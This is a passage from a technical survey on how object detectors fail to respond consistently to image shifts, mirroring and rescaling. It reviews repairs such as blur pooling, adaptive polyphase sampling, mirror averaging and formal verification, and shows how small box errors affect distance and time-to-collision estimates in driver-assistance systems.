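A detector can pass the tests for shifts and mirroring and still fail the test for rescaling. Suppose it always draws boxes one pixel too large on every side. A car 80 pixels wide then gets a box 82 pixels wide, wherever it is and whichever way it faces. In the half-size copy, the car is 40 pixels wide and its box is 42, which maps back to 84 rather than 82. This error is small, but it grows relative to the object as objects shrink, and size errors matter when software estimates the time to a collision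 from how fast a box grows. A useful test therefore reports the share of lost objects separately from the ratio of box widths before and after mapping back.

In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) shrank the inputs of 20 image classifiers and recorded the smallest size at which each kept a set fraction of its accuracy. More accurate models tolerated smaller sizes, with a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and minimum size. The stability of a model's internal features under shrinking had almost no correlation with minimum size (r = −0.003), so it can't replace measuring that size directly.

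### Scale-equivariant networks

Researchers have built networks that contain the missing filter sizes. Worrall and Welling (2019) treated shrinking as irreversible and made filters for whole-number scale factors by spacing out the filter's weights. Sosnovik and co-authors (2020) allowed other factors by building each filter as a weighted sum of fixed, smooth patterns, which they prepared in several sizes. The network learns one set of weights, which produces the same filter in every size. The output has an extra dimension for size, and when an object shrinks, its response moves along this dimension to a smaller copy of the filter.

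Kumar and colleagues put such filters into the backbone of GUP Net, a detector that estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image. Their reasoning is that when a car drives straight ahead, each surface facing the camera grows by a factor that depends on its distance. They compared the result with training on randomly resized images, using the AP of 3D boxes around cars in KITTI, a driving dataset:

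| Detector | Resized training images | AP, easy cars | AP, moderately difficult cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | No | 20.82 | 14.15 |
| GUP Net | Yes | 21.10 | 15.48 |
| DEVIANT, three filter sizes | No | 21.33 | 14.77 |
| DEVIANT, three filter sizes | Yes | 24.63 | 16.54 |
| DEVIANT, one filter size | Yes | 23.20 | 16.29 |

The new filters and the resized training images work best together. In the last row, the network has only one filter size and so no copies for a response to move between, yet it keeps about three quarters of the gain over GUP Net on moderately difficult cars. Most of that gain must come from something other than responses moving between copies, perhaps the smoothness of the filters. Kumar and colleagues did measure a lower equivariance error in the full network's features, though, by comparing the resized feature map with the feature map of the resized image.

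The built-in range is also narrow. The three filter sizes increase in steps of 10% of the smallest, so they span a factor of 1.2, while small and large objects in COCO differ by a factor of almost 20. The new backbone slightly lowered accuracy for ordinary two-dimensional boxes.

Another approach resamples the image so that the distance r from a chosen centre becomes ln r. Enlarging the image by a factor s then adds ln s, a shift that ordinary convolution can handle. However, the method loses translation equivariance because the resampling depends on the chosen centre. With this method, AP on moderately difficult cars fell to 6.77.

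Researchers have rarely applied scale-equivariant networks to standard object detection. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists their uses as classification, 2D tracking, classification of 3D objects, and 3D detection from one camera. The whole approach is limited because real objects change size separately. For example, a car ahead can shrink while the buildings beside it grow. Rahman and colleagues address this with a module that estimates how much each part of a feature map has stretched, undoes the stretching before a layer and restores it afterwards. This gives exact equivariance only if the estimate exactly follows changes in the image's scale. Rahman and colleagues report more consistent results for classification and for labelling pixels, but did not test bounding boxes.

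## Restoring the relations by design, by training and by proof

Engineers can redesign a detector to satisfy the relations better, train it to satisfy them, or leave it unchanged and check whether it satisfies them on a given image. These approaches offer different guarantees. For example, blur filters only reduce violations, while averaging a detector's outputs for an image and its mirror image removes mirror violations completely.

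### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's repair keeps the first step of max-pooling, taking the maximum at every position, but blurs the result before discarding every second value. The usual 3×3 blur filter has the rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1), all divided by 16. This is equivalent to averaging with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 along the rows and then along the columns.

On a row that alternates between −1 and +1, this average is always zero, so the filter removes the shortest possible ripple. It multiplies a ripple λ cells long by cos²(π/λ):

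| Length of the ripple in cells | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that remains | 0% | 25% | 50% | 85% |

With a stride of 2, only patterns with a wavelength longer than four cells avoid aliasing. The filter lets through some of the shorter wavelengths that cause aliasing and weakens some detail that the coarser grid could have kept.

Blurring turns Zhang's row of maxima, [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1], into [0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75]. Keeping every second value then gives either [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] or [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75]. These two results have the same average, which they didn't without the blur, but their patterns still differ because the row contains a ripple that repeats every four cells.

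A wider filter removes more of the short ripples, but Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) warn in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* that too much blurring can suppress details the network needs for recognition. Blurring also doesn't guarantee equivariance, because activation functions add new fine detail after the filter. In Manfredi and Wang's tests, it removed only about 30% of the AP50 gap.

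### Letting the image choose the grid

In 2021, Chaman and Dokmanić proposed adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which is exact for some shifts. An ordinary layer with a stride of 2 always keeps the even-numbered positions of a row. APS compares the even-numbered half with the odd-numbered half and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. On a two-dimensional map, it chooses among four candidate grids.

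Let r(u) be the full row, counted from 0, with halves y₀(n) = r(2n) and y₁(n) = r(2n + 1). If the row moves one place to the right and wraps around, the new halves are

y₀′(n) = r(2n − 1) = y₁(n − 1)

y₁′(n) = r(2n) = y₀(n)

The shift swaps the halves and moves one of them by a cell, but it doesn't change any values. The sums of squares stay the same, so APS keeps the same half. The next layer then receives the same map, either unmoved or moved by a whole number of cells, and the same reasoning applies there. This requires wrap-around padding, an even number of cells at each downsampling layer, and no ties between the halves' sums of squares.

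| Row | Even-numbered half | Odd-numbered half | What APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 7, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 7, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 7, 0, 0 (even) |
| 0, 0, 3, 7, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 7, 0, 0 | 0, 7, 0, 0 (odd) |

A classifier needs nothing more. A detector that sees only the last column, though, would draw its box in the same place both times, although the object has moved by one pixel. It must also store which half APS kept, as an offset p of 0 or 1, and use it to compute the position. The peak is in cell 1 both times, so its position is 2·1 + 0 = 2 before the shift and 2·1 + 1 = 3 after it. With five such layers, the centre of a box becomes

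x = 32i + p₁ + 2p₂ + 4p₃ + 8p₄ + 16p₅ + d

where i is the cell, d is the displacement that the head computes, and p₁ to p₅ are the offsets from the five layers. The anchors have to move with the grid as well, both in training and in use. When a feature pyramid enlarges a coarse map and adds it to a finer one, it must put each value back where it came from. Chaman and Dokmanić designed a matching upsampling layer for this purpose.

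The proof fails for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, because they change the values themselves. With linear interpolation, a half-pixel shift turns the first row in the table into 0, 1.5, 5, 4.5, 1, 0, 0, 0. The sums of squares of the two halves are now 26 and 22.5 instead of 49 and 13, so a little noise could change which half APS keeps. Scanvic and colleagues note that APS does not improve equivariance to such shifts.

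Real image borders cause a different failure. When a camera turns, new content enters on one side and changes the sums of squares. APS chooses one grid for the whole map, so a bright truck entering on the right can change the grid used for a car on the far left. In an ordinary convolutional network, the truck could affect the car's features only if it were inside their receptive field.

Saha and Gokhale (2024), in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling*, measured how well the guarantee holds at real image borders. They shifted ImageNet photographs by up to an eighth of their width and height and counted how often a ResNet-101 classifier gave two shifted versions the same class. APS raised this agreement from 87.6% to 100% for wrap-around shifts, but only from 89.1% to 91.0% for ordinary shifts.

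Singh and colleagues' own method, Gaussian-Hermite sampling, is also exact for whole-pixel wrap-around shifts. Each layer finds the largest value in its map and centres the map there. It then represents the map as a sum of smooth wave patterns and rebuilds a smaller map from them. The smaller map is identical for every shift, which makes the method invariant rather than equivariant. A detector using it would lose the car's position unless it stored the position of the maximum. With several objects in the image, the maximum could also jump from one to another.

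Singh and colleagues tested their method only on classification and left detection to future work. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier gave consistent answers for every shift with either their method or APS, and its accuracy was 95.5% with theirs and 94.5% with APS. Both methods took about ten times as long as max-pooling, while blurring took 1.5 times as long.

### How these methods perform in detectors

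Saha and Gokhale also introduce translation invariant polyphase sampling (TIPS) and test it in detectors. TIPS takes a weighted sum of the four grids instead of choosing one, and a small extra network computes the weights from the whole map. When the image moves by one pixel, the grids swap places but the weights do not, so the sum generally changes. TIPS therefore has no exact guarantee, although the classifiers that used it reached 100% consistency for wrap-around shifts. During training, Saha and Gokhale also shift the feature maps at random and train the network to undo the shift.

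They trained RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on COCO and measured the gap between the best and worst AP50, as Manfredi and Wang did:

| Downsampling | RetinaNet, ordinary shifts | RetinaNet, wrap-around shifts | Faster R-CNN, ordinary shifts | Faster R-CNN, wrap-around shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Blur filters | 3.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| APS | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
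| TIPS | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

TIPS has the smallest gap in every column, and its accuracy did not fall. But APS still has a gap for wrap-around shifts, where its proof implies there should be none. Zero padding, resizing the photographs before detection, or a head that doesn't receive the offsets would each violate the proof's conditions.

For Faster R-CNN under wrap-around shifts, only TIPS narrowed the gap in AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds. The gap was 3.4 points with max-pooling, 3.7 with blur filters, 3.6 with APS and 2.5 with TIPS. Blur filters and APS thus seem to have kept detections from disappearing without making the boxes follow the image more precisely.

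Three of the gaps for ordinary shifts (5.1, 3.4 and 6.4) are identical to those Manfredi and Wang published. Saha and Gokhale may have copied these numbers instead of retraining the detectors. If so, differences in training could explain part of the improvement.

### Alias-free networks

To handle shifts by fractions of a pixel, designers treat each feature map as samples of a smooth signal and ensure that no layer creates detail too fine for its grid. The UNet-AF network by Scanvic and colleagues replaces the blur filter with a nearly perfect one, which removes detail the coarser grid can't represent and leaves the rest alone. Its activation layers double the map's resolution, apply a smooth function, filter out the new fine detail, and return to the original resolution.

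Scanvic and colleagues started from an ordinary network and measured equivariance in decibels after each change:

| Network | Equivariance (dB) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 38.2 | 2,114 |
| + alias-free normalisation | 38.4 | 1,230 |
| + wrap-around padding | 43.2 | 982 |
| + filtered activation functions | 43.6 | 302 |
| + filtered enlargement of maps | 46.3 | 293 |
| + filtered downsampling | 81.6 | 290 |

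The changes before the last one together make the network seven times slower for a gain of 8 decibels. The last change adds 35 decibels with almost no further slowdown, because aliasing from downsampling dominates the error until then. A faster version processes 552 images per second but reaches only 49.4 decibels.

The high value also depends on wrap-around padding. With zero padding and the same wrap-around shifts, equivariance falls to 40.4 decibels, close to the ordinary network's value. The test images were only 128 pixels wide, so border errors probably affected the result more than they would in a road photograph.

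Scanvic and colleagues tested their network only on image restoration. A detector would also have to read its boxes from the smooth map without rounding to the nearest cell. Otherwise it would lose most of the benefit, as Wang and colleagues' pose networks did when only one of the two steps was fixed.

### Averaging over the mirror image

For mirroring, there is a repair that works with any detector and needs no retraining. Let F(x) be the detector's dense output, meaning the scores, displacements and sizes at all grid cells before NMS. Let M mirror an image, and let N make the matching change to the dense output by reversing the order of the columns and the sign of the horizontal displacements. Applying M twice restores the image, and applying N twice restores the output. Now run the detector on both versions and average:

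G(x) = ½ [F(x) + N F(M x)]

On the mirrored image, this gives

G(M x) = ½ [F(M x) + N F(M M x)] = ½ [F(M x) + N F(x)]

= N ½ [N F(M x) + F(x)] = N G(x)

The step to the second line uses N N = 1 and the fact that applying N to an average gives the same result as applying N to each value and then averaging. G therefore satisfies the mirroring relation exactly for every image. The proof doesn't depend on the filters, strides or padding inside F, so it also covers unpaired filters and the hidden one-pixel shift. Rounding doesn't break the relation either, because a computer gets the same result for a + b as for b + a.

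The network in the earlier example puts the left edge of a car at 402 on the photograph and, after mapping back, at 398 on the mirror image. Averaging the two predictions gives 400 for both images. If the network had predicted 402 both times, the average would also be 402, which is consistent but two pixels off.

The averaging has to happen before non-maximum suppression (NMS) because dense outputs correspond cell by cell, while two final lists of boxes would have to be matched first. NMS then preserves the relation unless overlapping candidates have exactly equal scores.

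The repair doubles the running time and can lose objects. Suppose the car scores 0.8 in one cell on the photograph, 0.8 in the neighbouring cell on the mirror image, and almost nothing elsewhere. After averaging, both cells score about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the car.

A similar construction works for whole-pixel shifts but needs one run per sampling phase, or 1,024 runs for a total stride of 32. Each run places the coarsest grid at a different offset, so together the runs give a prediction at every pixel, and this full-resolution map moves with the image. The equivariance is exact for wrap-around shifts if the network's padding also wraps around. At 10 milliseconds per run, one image would take about 10 seconds. Merging predictions from a few positions, as Manfredi and Wang did, is an approximation that takes less computation.

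This averaging does not carry over to scaling. Mirroring turns the pair {image, mirror image} into the same pair in reverse order, so the average contains the same two terms. If we instead average over an image at full, half and quarter size, halving the image gives copies at half, a quarter and an eighth of the original size. The average loses the full-size term and gains an eighth-size one, and a longer list of sizes has the same problem at its ends. Scale-equivariant networks have the same limitation.

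### Training for consistency

A consistency loss trains the network to make F(x) and N F(M x) agree, so that it no longer needs the average. The simplest form is the squared difference between the two outputs, summed over all cells. Jeong and co-authors introduced a loss of this type for detectors in 2019. The loss needs no labels, so training can include unannotated photographs, and it doesn't slow down the finished detector. It must be combined with an ordinary loss that uses labels, because a network that never detects anything also has zero consistency loss.

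A loss of zero on every training image establishes the relation only for those images. The detector will probably do well on similar ones, but if all the training photographs show daylight, training puts no limit on its mirror error at night.

Augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies to the training images, has the same limit. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe networks trained this way as memorising invariance. Saha and Gokhale trained ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet with different kinds of shifted images and measured how often the class stayed the same:

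| Training | Ordinary shifts | Wrap-around shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No shifted images | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Images with ordinary shifts | 84.5% | 81.3% |
| Images with wrap-around shifts | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Both kinds | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| TIPS, no shifted images | 87.4% | 100% |

Training with each kind of shift helped most when the test images were shifted in the same way, as expected if the network learns particular shifts rather than a general rule. All the gains were small. These results are for classification, but the text detector that Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger trained on a white "×" behaved similarly.

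### Checking every shift of an image

If a detector has no built-in guarantee, a tester can still prove that it satisfies the relation on a particular image by trying every case. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a tool called VeriVis for this purpose. It generates all the distinct copies that a transformation can produce, runs the vision system on each one, and reports any copy on which the system breaks a given rule. The numbers of copies differ greatly:

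| Transformation | Largest number of copies | For a 299×299 image |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring left to right, top to bottom, or both | 3 | 3 |
| Whole-pixel shifts | W·H | 89,401 |
| Scaling width and height separately | W²·H² | About 8 billion |

The rescaling relation uses the same factor for width and height, which makes the last number much smaller. Each of the W columns can land in at most W places and each of the H rows in at most H places, so at most W² + H² factors give different results, or 178,802 for this image.

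These counts are finite because VeriVis rounds every pixel to a whole-number position, so its guarantee does not cover an object that moves by half a pixel in front of a camera. For rescaling, this rounding is equivalent to the crudest resizing method.

Pei and colleagues checked twelve transformations on fifteen systems, including image classifiers, commercial image-recognition services and networks that steer cars. On average, the systems passed the checks on only about 31.7% of the images. Retraining on the failures reduced violations by up to 60.2%.

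None of the rules checked concerned bounding boxes, but a tester could apply the same pass-or-fail test to detectors. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 15² = 225 positions, which take 2.25 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run. The method treats the detector as a black box, so the check includes NMS and works for networks of any size.

A successful check covers only one image, so the next video frame needs its own. Pei and colleagues call a system locally safe if it obeys the rule for all transformed copies of one input, and globally safe if it does so for every possible input. It is impossible to establish global safety by testing every input, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of even 28 by 28 pixels. The proofs for mirror averaging and APS, however, hold for all images because they don't depend on what the image shows.

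### Bounding the boxes over a set of images

Random noise can change an image in too many ways to test each one, so verification tools calculate an interval for each output that is guaranteed to contain every value the network could produce. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use such intervals to find the lowest IoU a predicted box could have with the true box.

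Suppose the true box of the car is (400, 300, 480, 420), and a tool has shown that each predicted edge is within two pixels of its true position. The simple way to bound the IoU is to bound each step of its formula separately. The shared area is at least 76 × 116 = 8,816 square pixels. The predicted box covers at most 84 × 124 = 10,416, so the union is at most 9,600 + 10,416 − 8,816 = 11,200. This gives a lower bound of about 0.79, which is loose because the calculation treats the predicted box as both as small as possible and as large as possible.

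Cohen and colleagues avoid this contradiction. They show that the IoU rises when an edge moves towards its true position and falls when it moves away, wherever the other edges are. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. In the example, the smallest box is the worst, with an IoU of 8,816/9,600, or 0.92.

They tested the method on two small networks that output a single box:

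- One locates handwritten digits in images of 90 by 90 pixels. It has two convolution layers and two fully connected layers, with about 2 million weights.
- The other locates runways in aerial images of 256 by 256 pixels. It has three convolution layers and three fully connected layers, with about 17 million weights.

The perturbations were noise and changes in brightness and contrast. For the runway network and noise, they could prove an IoU of at least 0.5 for these shares of about 40 images:

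| Largest change per pixel | Simple bounds | Exact bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |

The better bounds make a large difference, but the perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The network may still work correctly on an image without a proof, because the intervals may be too wide to prove it.

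The method does not yet cover equivariance, because Cohen and colleagues assume that the true box stays fixed. It could be extended to shifts by fractions of a pixel. With linear interpolation, a shift by t between 0 and 1 gives the image (1 − t)·I(u) + t·I(u − 1). Each pixel value changes linearly with t, as it does when the brightness changes, so the same tools could bound the predicted edges. The tester would then compare the predicted edges with those of a true box that moves by t.

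*Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) also applies verification to detectors. Neither group's method handles a complete modern detector, including NMS.

An annual contest for verification tools shows how small the networks still are. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a reduced YOLOv2 detector with a 52×52-pixel input and a 13×13 grid. Each cell predicts five boxes, for a total of 845. A tool has to prove that, under any bounded change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. This requirement applies to the raw outputs before NMS and sets no explicit limit on how far the box may move. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the same task and network.

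Full-size detectors can be verified if a probabilistic guarantee is enough. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate the range of a YOLO network's outputs under randomly distributed perturbations. They then formally verify NMS for all outputs in that range and refine the range where it is too wide. Their goal is to show that small perturbations do not make an object disappear, and they report that the method scales to YOLO models of practical size.

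For example, if 3,000 random perturbations of an image cause no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 perturbations from the same distribution would cause one. Rare failures may still exist, and the guarantee applies only to that image and that distribution. For shifts of a few whole pixels, the exhaustive check gives a stronger result with fewer runs, because 225 cover every case.

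## What box errors do to distance estimates and driving decisions

A box that sits one pixel too high hardly changes AP50, but a car's software may use the lower edge of that box to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. With a typical camera, a one-pixel error in that edge changes the estimate by 7 centimetres at 10 metres and by almost 7 metres at 100 metres.

### Distance from the lower edge

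Suppose a camera looks straight ahead from a height h above a flat road. A point on the road at distance Z lies h below the camera, so it appears y = f·h/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The lower edge of a vehicle's box marks roughly where the tyres touch the road, which gives

Z = f·h / y

The derivative with respect to y is −f·h/y². Substituting y = f·h/Z turns its size into Z²/(f·h), the distance error per pixel. It grows with the square of the distance. For f = 1000 pixels and h = 1.5 metres:

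| True distance | Lower edge below the horizon | Error per pixel | Error as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 0.07 m | 0.7% |
| 25 m | 60 pixels | 0.4 m | 1.7% |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 1.7 m | 3.3% |
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 6.7 m | 6.7% |

In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) worked out how imaging geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing-speed estimates. They built a single-camera adaptive cruise control system and ran it in a test vehicle. They put the distance error at about 10% at 90 metres, according to Adrian's (2025) summary in *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation*. For the example camera, a one-pixel error at that range produces a 6% distance error, which would be larger with a lower mounting point or a shorter focal length. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry*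 (2020) also computes distance from the box's position relative to the horizon and the camera's known height.

The pixels in the table are camera-image pixels. If the program halves the image's width and height before detection, a one-pixel error at the network's input becomes a two-pixel error in the camera image, which doubles the distance error.

Errors in the assumed horizon also affect the distance estimate. If the car's nose dips by 0.1 degrees and the software doesn't correct for it, the assumed horizon is off by 1.7 pixels, which changes the estimate at 100 metres by about 12 metres. On a bumpy road, horizon errors can affect the estimate more than a one-pixel box error.

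Sideways errors matter much less. A one-pixel horizontal shift moves a car's estimated position by Z/f metres, or 5 centimetres at 50 metres. A lane 3.5 metres wide spans 70 pixels at that distance, so a detector would have to misplace a box by many pixels to put a car in the wrong lane.

In the earlier NMS example, a change of 0.01 in two scores replaced the car's box with one whose right edge was 12 pixels too far right and whose lower edge was 2 pixels too low. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, its original 80-pixel-wide box corresponds to a distance of 22.5 metres. At that distance, the error in the right edge is 27 centimetres. The distance estimated from the lower edge falls to 21.8 metres, and the distance estimated from the box's width falls to 20.5 metres, because the new box is 88 pixels wide.

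### Time to collision from the growth of a box

A driving system also needs to know how soon it would hit the object. *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System* describes a system that estimates this time from the change in the vehicle's size in the image. It doesn't require the true width W. The width of the box is w = f·W/Z, so if the distance shrinks from Z₁ to Z₂ during a time Δt, the box grows by the factor S = w₂/w₁ = Z₁/Z₂. At a constant closing speed v, the remaining time is

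T = Z₂ / v = Δt / (S − 1)

because S − 1 = (Z₁ − Z₂)/Z₂ = v·Δt/Z₂.

Take a car 1.8 metres wide at 50 metres, with a closing speed of 10 m/s. Its box is 36 pixels wide. After 0.1 seconds the car is 49 metres away and its box is 36.7 pixels wide, so the whole signal is 0.7 pixels. An error of one pixel in the second width either halves the estimated time or makes the car seem to move away:

| Interval | Growth of the box | Correct time | Second box one pixel too wide | Second box one pixel too narrow |
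|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.7 pixels | 4.9 s | 2.1 s | Car seems to recede |
| 0.5 s | 4 pixels | 4.5 s | 3.6 s | 6.0 s |
| 1 s | 9 pixels | 4.0 s | 3.6 s | 4.5 s |

Differences between distances are just as sensitive to box errors. If the measured change in distance between two frames 0.1 seconds apart is wrong by 1.7 metres, the estimated closing speed is wrong by 17 m/s, which is more than the true speed.

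A box that is always one pixel too wide does little harm here. Its width would grow from 37 to 37.7 pixels, giving a time of 5.0 seconds instead of 4.9. The dangerous errors are those that change between frames, and violations of translation equivariance can do this because they vary with the object's position. A detector can therefore have a small average box error and still produce poor estimates of closing speed.

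### What reduces the harm

The simplest remedy is to wait longer between the two measurements. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a study of perception and braking in simulation, estimates time to collision from how much a box grows over 0.5 seconds. But a longer interval reflects older motion, so the estimate lags when the car ahead brakes.

Most systems also track objects. A tracker links the boxes of one object across frames and keeps an estimate of its distance and speed. The usual method is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next distance and then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

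estimate = prediction + K·(measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. With K = 0.2, a prediction of 50 metres and a measurement of 51.7 metres give an estimate of 50.3 metres, so only a fifth of the measurement's error reaches the estimate.

Averaging helps for the same reason. If the errors in n frames are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging ten frames therefore reduces a standard deviation of one pixel to about 0.3 pixels.

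In a patent application, Stein, Ferencz and Avni estimate the distance to a vehicle from its width. A vehicle's true width stays constant, so the software can filter its width estimate over many frames and then combine it with new measurements. This method also doesn't depend on the horizon.

Other sensors can measure distance without using the box's geometry. Lidar does this with laser pulses, and radar also measures closing speed. The camera's box then mainly serves to identify the object, although a badly placed box could still lead the software to pick laser or radar returns from the wrong object. Planning margins absorb part of the remaining error, so a car that keeps a gap of 50 metres can tolerate an error of 1.7 metres.

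### Errors that persist

Filters and averages work well only if the errors differ from frame to frame. Geometry suggests that errors caused by sampling phase often don't, although nobody appears to have measured how long they last in driving video.

The lower edge of the car at 50 metres is 30 pixels below the horizon and moves down the image as the gap closes. It completes a 32-pixel cycle, like the one in the forum experiment with YOLOv8, when it is 62 pixels below the horizon. The car is then 24 metres away, and 2.6 seconds have passed, or 77 frames at 30 frames per second. In the first half second the edge moves only 3 pixels, so a filter that averages 15 frames mostly averages the same error. If the car ahead keeps a constant distance, the phase may hardly change.

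With a constant measurement error of 1.7 metres and K = 0.2, the filter's estimate is off by 0.3 metres after one frame and 1.5 metres after ten. For partly correlated errors, the standard deviation of the average is

σ·√[(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n]

where ρ is the correlation between any two frames. With ρ = 0.9, averaging ten frames reduces an error of one pixel only to 0.95 pixels. The filter also becomes overconfident, because it lowers P after each measurement as if the measurement had brought new information.

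Real cameras shake, which weakens this argument. If a camera pitches by a quarter of a degree, the image moves by about 4 pixels, which is half a cell on a grid with a stride of 8 but an eighth of a cell on a grid with a stride of 32. Vibration may therefore randomise errors from fine grids more than errors from coarse ones. Vibration doesn't help much when a car waits at a red light that lies in a blind band like the one Alsallakh and colleagues found, since neither the car nor the light is moving.

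For missed and false detections, there is direct evidence that persistence matters. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that trackers usually treat a detector's failures as independent over time, while real failures tend to last for several frames. In one of their examples, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames. The tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed and expects a miss in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car still exists falls to

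0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

Motro and Ghosh instead let each object switch between a detectable and an undetectable state. One miss then makes further misses more likely, and the probability stays at 0.875. The tracker keeps tracking the car and can match it to the box in the next frame.

They made a similar change for false detections, which often stay in one place for several frames, and tested both changes on ten scenes from KITTI. The score is tracking accuracy in percent, which counts missed vehicles, false vehicles and mix-ups between vehicles as errors:

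| Detector | Both changes | Without persistent misses | Without persistent false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, a strong lidar detector | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones, a lightweight lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| Camera detector with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Modelling persistent false detections gained 5 to 14 points, while modelling persistent misses gained about one point or less. The tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others, which may have left few unexplained misses.

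Displaced boxes received less attention. Motro and Ghosh treated errors in position and size as independent noise and acknowledged that this may not be realistic. For the camera detector, they did store a lasting distance error for each vehicle but didn't test how much that helped.

*Deep LG-Track* (2025) criticises a related simplification in most trackers, which use the same measurement variance R for every box although boxes differ in quality. Its tracker adjusts R partly according to the detector's confidence, which should help if badly placed boxes also have low scores. It would not remove an error that the detector repeats in every frame with high confidence.

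### Displaced boxes and missing boxes

The most detailed simulation of such errors injects them directly into a detector's output. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied a simulated car with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. The emergency brake acts when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. In 720 runs without injected errors, they report no collisions. With errors, they found:

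| Injected error | Result |
|---|---|
| Car ahead missing for more than 0.4 s | Collisions in 27.3% of motorway runs, with braking 0.6 s late on average |
| Distance 20% too large | Braking 0.5 s late on average, and a time to collision below 1 s in 18.7% of runs |
| Non-existent obstacle | Emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs |
| Detections that alternate between frames | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

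Losing track of a car did the most harm because the controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared and had to estimate the danger from scratch. The paper doesn't name the simulator or give the number of runs for each type of error, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the mechanism. The errors also imitate attacks on lidar and may be larger or last longer than an ordinary detector's.

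For the example camera, a lower edge 2.5 pixels too high makes the estimated distance 20% too large at 100 metres. At 50 metres, the same 20% error requires a shift of 5 pixels. But the emergency brake acts much closer to the obstacle. Its threshold of 1.2 seconds is 12 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and at that distance the edge would have to be about 21 pixels too high to cause a 20% error. Equivariance violations of a pixel or two can't cause an error that large.

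Errors in a box matter more when a car has to decide while an object is still far away, though a missing box is dangerous at any distance. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, and at that range each pixel of error changes the estimated distance by almost 4 metres.

Trackers can bridge only short gaps in detection. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, deals with "detector flicker", in which an object disappears for a single frame. An ordinary tracker may delete the object and wait for several new detections before reporting it again, which turns a one-frame miss into a gap of several frames. *Albireo* keeps objects it recently detected with confidence for up to two missed frames. In pilot tests, keeping them for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. *Beyond Kalman Filters* (2024) reports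 that a Kalman filter's errors build up quickly over several missed detections, often until the predicted box drifts out of the picture.

A miss that depends on sampling phase could easily last longer than a two-frame limit. If a detector misses the approaching car over 3 pixels of its path down the image, the miss lasts about half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames per second.

Rules against false alarms can make the effects of flicker worse. Ganiuly and colleagues reduced false emergency braking by 63.7% by requiring an obstacle to be present for three frames in a row. Suppose a stricter system requires four frames in a row, and the detector misses a pedestrian in every fourth frame. The system never reacts, even though the detector finds the pedestrian 75% of the time. A fallback that slows the car when detections become unstable prevents this. In the simulation, it lowered the collision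 rate from 27.3% to 9.4% when a car was missing from the detections, and increased travel time by 6.8%.

Sideways errors cause trouble when they make the software place a vehicle in the wrong lane. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, by deliberately falsifying lidar data shared between vehicles. Shifting a vehicle's apparent position into the car's lane made the car brake on a clear road. Shifting a stopped vehicle's apparent position out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases.

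### Counting only the failures that affect driving

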